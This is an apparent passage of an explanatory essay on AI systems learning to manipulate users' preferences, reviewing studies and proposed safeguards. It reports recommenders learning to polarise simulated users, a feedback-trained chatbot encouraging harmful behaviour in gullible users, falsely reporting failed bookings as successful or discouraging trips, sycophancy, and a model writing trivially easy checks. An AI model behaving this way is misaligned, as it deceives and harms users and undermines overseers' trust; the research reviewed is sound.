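Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if the developer learns those preferences while he is in his natural state. Each conspiracy theory he is shown then lowers the system's score by 100 points, no matter how often he sees them, so the system doesn't show him any.

But suppose the developer first measures Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories then earns 100 points at every step, and doing nothing loses 100. If Bob loses interest, the highest-scoring policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because as long as he is a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

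Lock-in could be common, since developers often learn people's tastes from years of behaviour on a platform that may have shaped those tastes. It can also happen when no system has influenced the person before. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

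The initial-reward objective can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. To satisfy that ambition, an assistant should push him into writing poetry and keep him writing it, even though he would then score every step at −10.

Another problem is that when someone rates an interaction afterward, the system may already have influenced them. If only Bob's final opinion counts, turning him into a conspiracy theorist can increase the system's reward even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues argue that this setup resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which people compare answers after reading them.

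### Tests on simulated users

These examples show which policies would score well, but a real training process might never find them. The first tests used simulated users, partly because deliberately training a system to manipulate real people would be unethical.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences in a way that increases their engagement later. The paper compares a recommender's behavior with the behavior the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences, and counts any difference as tampering.

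Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simple recommender to show five simulated users 30 political posts each, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

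An invented calculation shows how tampering with a user can increase clicks. If the system showed the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, she would click on 12 of them on average (30 × 0.4). Suppose it instead began with ten right-wing posts, and these raised her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%. She would click on only one of those ten, but on 15 of the 20 left-wing posts that followed, for a total of 16.

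The recommender learned roughly this strategy. For partisan users, it used about the first quarter of the posts to identify the user's side, showed mostly posts from the other side in the second quarter, and spent the second half showing posts the user now liked more than before. It did the same with partisan users who weren't in its training. But it showed the centrist user centrist posts, because its recommendations couldn't change that user's preferences.

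A much simpler recommender, which chose posts at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. The trained recommender learned to tamper every time the researchers repeated the training, even though this strategy gained it few extra clicks. The researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can discover and exploit such an effect, but not that real feeds do so.

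In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

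When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to identify these users even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the error. Because admitting the failure tended to bring bad ratings, the chatbot learned to tell users the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to give false confirmations, but it learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

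The researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour, and the conversations lasted only one or two rounds. Most of the settings also provide little evidence about changing preferences. The therapy chatbot encouraged desires that users already had, and the booking chatbot mainly hid a failure. The closest test involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. But the researchers call this setting unrealistic, because the users had a good experience afterwards and rewarded the chatbot for it.

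### Evidence from real users

More evidence about real users has appeared since 2024. The GPT-4o update was an early sign that training on users' ratings can make a model sycophantic, and a Meta experiment shows the effects of such training in more detail.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three chatbots to maximise a combination of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, with no, moderate or high weight on hearts. Real users got one of the three at random.

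| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a chatbot may have more opportunity to affect how people feel about their lives.

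This is good evidence that training on real feedback changes what users see, sometimes in ways that earn approval without helping them, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' beliefs or preferences changed. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1.0 to 1.3 hearts per thousand messages.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied how people rate conversations that could influence them in harmful ways. They used software to search real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", such as Claude confirming a user's unfounded suspicions, telling them whether their partner is a bad person, or writing personal messages for them to send. Each type occurred in its severe form in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

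In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. When harm seemed to have already happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, and most expressed no regret. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often because they had realised this and regretted it. This suggests that users penalise harmful influence mainly when they notice it.

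These are correlations, and users rated whole conversations, so we don't know how the same people would have rated more careful answers. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

Training will not necessarily reward such influence either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer, and its scores serve as the reward in training. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share with disempowerment potential. The model was therefore safer than one would expect from the raw ratings, but it did not reliably protect users.

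### Where excessive agreement comes from

An assistant that agrees with everything a person says can strengthen the preferences they already have, much as Charlie's chatbot does, even if it doesn't give them new ones. Feedback rewards this if agreeable answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically. Suppose an assistant agrees with half of users' mistaken claims. If its agreeable answers get an average reward of 0.6 and its corrections get 0.5, a little training will make it agree more often. It will agree less often if the averages are reversed. People's bias towards agreement can create a gap that favours agreeable answers, and training can then amplify that bias. In the paper's computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every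 configuration tested.

The bias in the data may be modest, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable chatbot answer than the less agreeable one in three datasets of human judgements. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

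People often preferred agreement because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. Which annotators a developer chooses, and what it asks them to judge, may therefore determine whether a model learns to flatter people who are in the wrong.

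Developers also use language models as judges in training, with written instructions about what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 apparently benign values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had a model turn each one into scoring instructions. The instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

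The researchers used these instructions to train copies of a small model, and trained other copies with instructions favouring the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps. But the researchers had hand-picked these values, and randomly chosen ones raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

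Personalisation had a larger effect than the scoring instructions. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the profile and the question. The users were synthetic, and the researchers warn that these figures don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

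This result shows that a model can treat people differently as soon as it has information about them. It doesn't show that feedback rewarded the extra agreement, because the researchers added a profile without further training. But training on feedback could then reward whichever treatment wins approval from each kind of user.

### How resistance could affect what a system learns

No experiment has tested what happens when real users resist a system that keeps learning from them. Resistance could fail in two ways, but both are inferences from training results and tests of users' defences.

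First, distrust could hide influence from the developer. In the experiment with warning labels, people trusted a flattering chatbot less, but there was no reliable sign that it influenced them less. Suppose an assistant can support a user's opinion either by praising it openly or by selecting facts that favour it, and each moves the user's views by 5 points. At first, 60% of users give the praise a thumbs-up and 55% give the selected facts a thumbs-up. After a warning about flattery, the figure for praise falls to 40%. Training on these ratings would now favour selecting facts. Users would complain less about flattery, but their views would still move by 5 points.

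The booking experiment showed a similar shift towards subtler influence, although there a filter had blocked the obvious tactic, rather than wary users. Users' choices can also mislead developers. More than half of the people who used the persuasive shopping chatbot picked a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. A system that learned from those choices would treat the books as what people wanted, and might even count a distrustful shopper's choice as especially strong evidence of a real preference.

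Second, a system that adapts to each user could influence only the people who don't resist. The simulated recommender left the centrist user alone because tampering didn't work, and the therapy chatbot behaved well with users who didn't reward harmful advice. Resisting successfully would protect that user, but the system could still be rewarded for influencing others. If it moved 2% of users by 20 points and the rest not at all, the average change would be only 0.4 points. A study of the whole population could easily miss this, and so could an auditor whose test accounts behaved like wary users.

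Partial resistance may only delay influence. Suppose Bob is stubborn, and the system has to show him ten conspiracy theories, losing 100 points each time, before he changes. With the paper's numbers, influencing him then yields more total points than leaving him alone from the 23rd step instead of the third. That would protect him from a system trained to look only a few steps ahead, but a short-video app may show someone hundreds of clips a day. If Bob never gives in, every attempt loses points, and the system's best policy is to leave him alone.

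Some forms of resistance could also invite more flattery. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without profiles, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when users seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which took users' openness into account. But if the gap is real, an assistant may stop correcting users who make it clear that nobody will change their minds.

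## Ways for an assistant to learn preferences without rewarding influence

Developers decide what a system's training rewards, so users can't stop it from being rewarded for changing their preferences. Developers could choose more carefully whose judgement counts, penalise the system for shifting people's preferences, or make it plan less far ahead. They could also collect better evidence of what people want.

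### Shorter planning horizons

A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which its training adds up rewards. Carroll and colleagues explain that a shorter horizon can weaken the incentive to change people in two ways. Some influence takes many steps, so if it takes 50 videos to turn a casual viewer into a devoted fan, a system whose training covers only ten can't learn to do it. Influence may also lower reward at first, and a short horizon can end before later gains make up for the loss. Changing Bob increases total reward only over three or more steps, so a system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves him alone.

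But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harm from influence, as with clickbait. Suppose an ordinary video is worth 5 points to a viewer. A clickbait video is worth 7, but it damages the viewer's trust so badly that every later video is worth only 2. A system that counts only the next video shows clickbait. A system that counts the next two gets 9 points if it starts with clickbait and at least 10 if it starts with an ordinary video. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

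A horizon of exactly two steps would avoid both problems in these examples, but real feeds have no such number. Viewers may take months to give up on a feed full of clickbait, while a change in their tastes may start to increase the system's reward within an evening. A horizon long enough to include viewers leaving could then also reward the system for changing their tastes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train a system over a short horizon while keeping some foresight. Training counts only the reward for the system's next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing how it turns out. In one test, a language model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored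 lower on the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on independent, high-quality checks.

An overseer could reward Alice's assistant for suggesting a healthy dinner even if she grumbled about it. The assistant would gain nothing from making her easier to please next month. This application is untested, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent sycophancy, which can occur within a single answer. The system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, a serious weakness if that person is Alice. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, because it may also stop those systems from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

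### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues also compare eight notions of alignment, which are rules for whose judgement a system should try to satisfy.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Permits unwanted influence: rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits even more: earlier objections count for nothing |
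| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Permits unwanted influence, and can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Permits influence that those preferences favour |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop exactly as they would have without the system | Forbids nearly everything |
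| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step at a time | Permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Permits unwanted influence, and somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Forbids nearly everything |

The last notion, ParetoUD ("Pareto-unambiguous desirability"), seems the safest. It forbids any policy that would ever show Bob a conspiracy theory, because every such policy would leave his natural self worse off. But it would also stop Diana's AI trainer from ever nudging her, because her case has the same numbers, even though she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised.

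Better measurement would not solve this problem, because the comparison already assumes that the developer knows every version of a person's preferences and how the system's actions change them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Penalising the shifts a system causes

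Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers predict a recommender's effects on people's preferences before releasing it. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose.
2. Train a model to infer from each person's history what they will prefer next. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, the model learns by predicting the person's next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
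3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers some items, the model predicts a choice, and both go into the history for the next round. Repeating this gives a forecast of how preferences would drift.
4. Choose "safe" shifts to use as a baseline. The researchers use two: no change from people's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if people got random recommendations, which they call the natural shift.
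5. Train the recommender to earn engagement while penalising it for departing from these baselines.

The penalty works by judging the items people choose from three points of view:

score = value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two baselines matter. The researchers weighted all three parts equally. A recommender that turned people into fans of something they had disliked would do well on the first part and badly on the second.

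The table shows the results for recommenders that planned several steps ahead and trained on the learned model of users.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Natural | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the recommender pushed users towards a narrow range of preferences, and they ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would, on balance, have disliked. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 14%. When the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, the loss was 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement for revenue might disagree. A recommender that planned only one step ahead, with no penalty, pushed users in the same direction as the long-range one, but less strongly.

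The learned model also overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total score, giving 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a developer with only these estimates would have underestimated the harm.

The researchers could know the users' true preferences because all the users were simulated. Each user's preferences were a single position on a circle, and each user's history was only ten steps long. The researchers also built in an incentive to manipulate users by making those with certain preferences behave more predictably and so produce more engagement. Real preferences depend on many other things, such as beliefs about the world, and the method might need far more data to capture them.

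### What the penalty weight and the baseline decide

An invented example with a simpler penalty shows how much depends on the developer's choices. Suppose a student's interest in chemistry starts the term at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would reach 0.34 with random recommendations, and it reaches 0.50 with recommender A. Of that 0.20 rise, 0.04 would have happened anyway, so the induced shift, meaning the part the system caused, is 0.16.

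Recommender B raises the student's interest to only 0.36, an induced shift of 0.02. It also earns less engagement, 93 points against 100 for A. The developer scores them with this formula:

score = engagement − λ × size of the induced shift

If the penalty weight λ is 20, A scores higher than B, 96.8 to 92.6. If λ is 100, B scores higher, 91 to 84. The two are equal at λ = 50. The data can't show which weight is right, because the weight is how much engagement the developer would give up to avoid a shift.

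The baseline matters just as much. The next table keeps λ at 100.

| Baseline | Interest under the baseline | Induced shift with A | Induced shift with B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.06 | 80 | 87 |
| Random recommendations | 0.34 | +0.16 | +0.02 | 84 | 91 |
| A good chemistry teacher | 0.46 | +0.04 | −0.10 | 96 | 83 |

Compared with a good teacher, A barely shifts the student's interest, while B holds it back. A company that wanted to release A could choose this baseline to get a favorable result.

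Random recommendations are an odd stand-in for having no recommender, since people would then ask friends, search or do something else. Carroll and colleagues present them only as an approximation. But platforms can measure what happens when recommendations are random, as one did in Kalra's experiment.

### Treating resistance as evidence

These methods all infer what people want from their behaviour, and resistance makes that behaviour harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that data on people who behave strategically depend partly on the algorithm that was running when the data were collected.

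Suppose a listener likes half the songs she hears and skips 80% of those she dislikes. If she skips only 10% of the songs she likes, the chance that she dislikes a skipped song is 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If she also skips strategically, so that she skips 40% of the songs she likes, the chance falls to 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2). A system that ignores strategic behaviour will overestimate the chance that she dislikes a song she skips.

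Attempts to protect users can distort the data too. Luo and colleagues conclude from the bedtime campaign that platforms should judge such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system, because people's responses become training data. If a warning made people skip a topic for a week, the feed might keep hiding that topic after the warning ended. Developers could label data from such periods and give them less weight, though none of these studies has tested this.

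A correction may show what someone wants to want better than a skip does. A man might watch betting videos at night and press "Not interested" on them in the morning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from immediate urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. The man's viewing reflects an urge, and pressing the button may reflect the kind of person he wants to be. A system that adds both signals to one score will follow whichever he sends more often. It could instead keep separate estimates of what he watches and what he wants to watch.

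Corrections can also be ambiguous. Someone who switches personalisation off may object to the data collection but like the recommendations. Someone who tells an assistant to be critical may want criticism of their business plan but not of their marriage. An optional question about the reason, with answers such as "I like this but want less of it", could help distinguish these cases, though this proposal too is untested.

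What people do and what they say they prefer can differ a great deal even when nobody is resisting. In an experiment reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each compared four chatbots. The chatbot they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases. But their stated preferences matched behavioural signals, such as which chatbot they wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

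### Asking before recommending

A system could record what people say they want before it shows them anything. This would give researchers a reference point for measuring later changes.

People have information about their own tastes that recommenders lack. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied a prompt on the film site MovieLens that asked members how they would rate films they had not seen. In the 551 cases where the member rated the film at least a day later, members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the forecasts to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared prediction error by 26%.

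However, 98.8% of the 3 million prompts went unanswered, so the people who answered may be unusual. The trained recommenders were also about as good at ranking a member's films. The bigger problem for protecting preferences is timing. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier MovieLens experiment in which recommendations changed what people expected to enjoy, so asking after a recommendation would record some of the influence as the person's own taste.

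For assistants, too, it matters when users state their preferences. Kirk and colleagues trained two of their chatbots on ratings people gave after reading answers. These chatbots became more sycophantic and tried harder to form a relationship with the user, and participants preferred them. Preferences that someone writes down before a conversation can't reward flattery in that conversation.

People also seem to prefer being asked about their preferences to having them inferred. Participants rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit preferences at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history.

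### Keeping dated versions

A statement of preferences can go out of date. Participants in research by Kirk and colleagues wrote descriptions in 2023 of how they wanted AI to behave. When they saw these again in 2025, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, although 47% made edits. The true stability may be lower, because people may agree with their own words more readily than they would write the same thing again.

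Life events can change preferences faster. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated six preferences related to something they planned to do, such as starting a new activity, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then tested 25 leading models on simulated users whose preferences had changed over six months of conversation. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, then wanted direct advice. She mentioned the new job but never said that her preference had changed. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model got 52.8% of the questions right, on a test that Li and colleagues had filtered to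 be hard. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points.

This supports keeping dated records and asking people to confirm changes, instead of relying on an assistant to infer them. An assistant could act on the latest record and keep the older ones for comparison. If Ruth's notes showed that she had gone from cautious to eager about borrowing over a month of encouraging chats, the assistant could point this out and ask whether anything else had changed. HorizonBench doesn't test this use, because its simulated users change because of life events, never because of the assistant.

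Some designers are trying to make such updates part of everyday use. *Compass* (2026) describes a social media feed that prompts people to reflect on what they want as they scroll. A ten-day test compared this feed with ordinary manual settings, but it had only 15 users, whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts and word of mouth. A test that small can reveal design problems, but it can't establish whether the prompts protect users' preferences.

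### Unpersonalised comparison periods

Dated records show that a preference changed, but not whether the system changed it. To find out, a developer could give a randomly chosen group of users an unpersonalised version for a while and ask all users the same questions before and after. Comparing how the two groups' answers changed would estimate the effect of personalisation and provide a measured baseline for a penalty on influence.

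Experiments with real people suggest that such effects are measurable. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for sharing emotions in future. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have faded later. The researchers therefore worked with OpenAI on a month-long experiment that randomly assigned people to talk with an AI each day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

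A short break from personalisation would underestimate its influence on people the system has already changed, since switching off the algorithm on X seemed to undo little of its effect. It would be better to keep a random group of new users on the unpersonalised version from the start. That group would miss any benefits of personalisation, and its members might still use other personalised services.

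### Leaving room for growth

A strong objection to all these protections is that people need to change. Someone who takes up chemistry, becomes a parent or moves abroad may come to value things they could not have appreciated before. An assistant that held them to their old preferences would hinder that change.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this danger mathematically. In their model, a person's values adapt to changing circumstances, while an assistant pulls them back towards its record of what the person used to value. If circumstances change at a steady speed, the person's values trail behind the best-adapted ones by a constant distance:

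lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Here v is how fast circumstances change, w is how quickly the person learns from them, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. With the paper's default values (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice the 0.04 it would be with no assistant. If the assistant updated its record twice as fast, the lag would fall to 0.06.

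In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, people whose assistants pulled harder on their preferences also recovered more slowly after a sudden change in circumstances. Those whose assistants pulled hardest could stay badly adapted and still use them heavily, because the user and the assistant still agreed.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real assistants. One assumption is that assistants pull people towards their past. Another is that some set of values suits the circumstances best, so someone who refused to adapt to a cruel society would count as lagging behind. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

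The best reply to the objection is to limit influence rather than ban it. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting both how far in total and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to a baseline that suits the setting. For an educational system, the baseline could be a human tutor. By that standard, recommender A shifts the student's interest in chemistry by only 0.04, so a reasonable limit would allow it. ParetoUD might forbid the same recommender if the student started out disliking chemistry.

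Kanwal and Tran add that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which people's preferences depend. This helps distinguish Bob, whose preferences would change because conspiracy theories gave him false beliefs, from Diana, who learns from experience that she likes to exercise. They also require that people endorse the outcome afterwards, but this would not help Bob, because he would endorse it once he was a conspiracy theorist.

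The proposal is untested, and it leaves the limits, the baseline and the measure of preferences for others to choose. Users could make some of these choices themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can judge both outcomes and changes in their own preferences. Alice could then tell her assistant that it may try to change her taste in food but not her politics. Her instructions would be a better guide than a baseline the company picked, but they wouldn't settle what the assistant should do when she changes her mind and asks for fast food.
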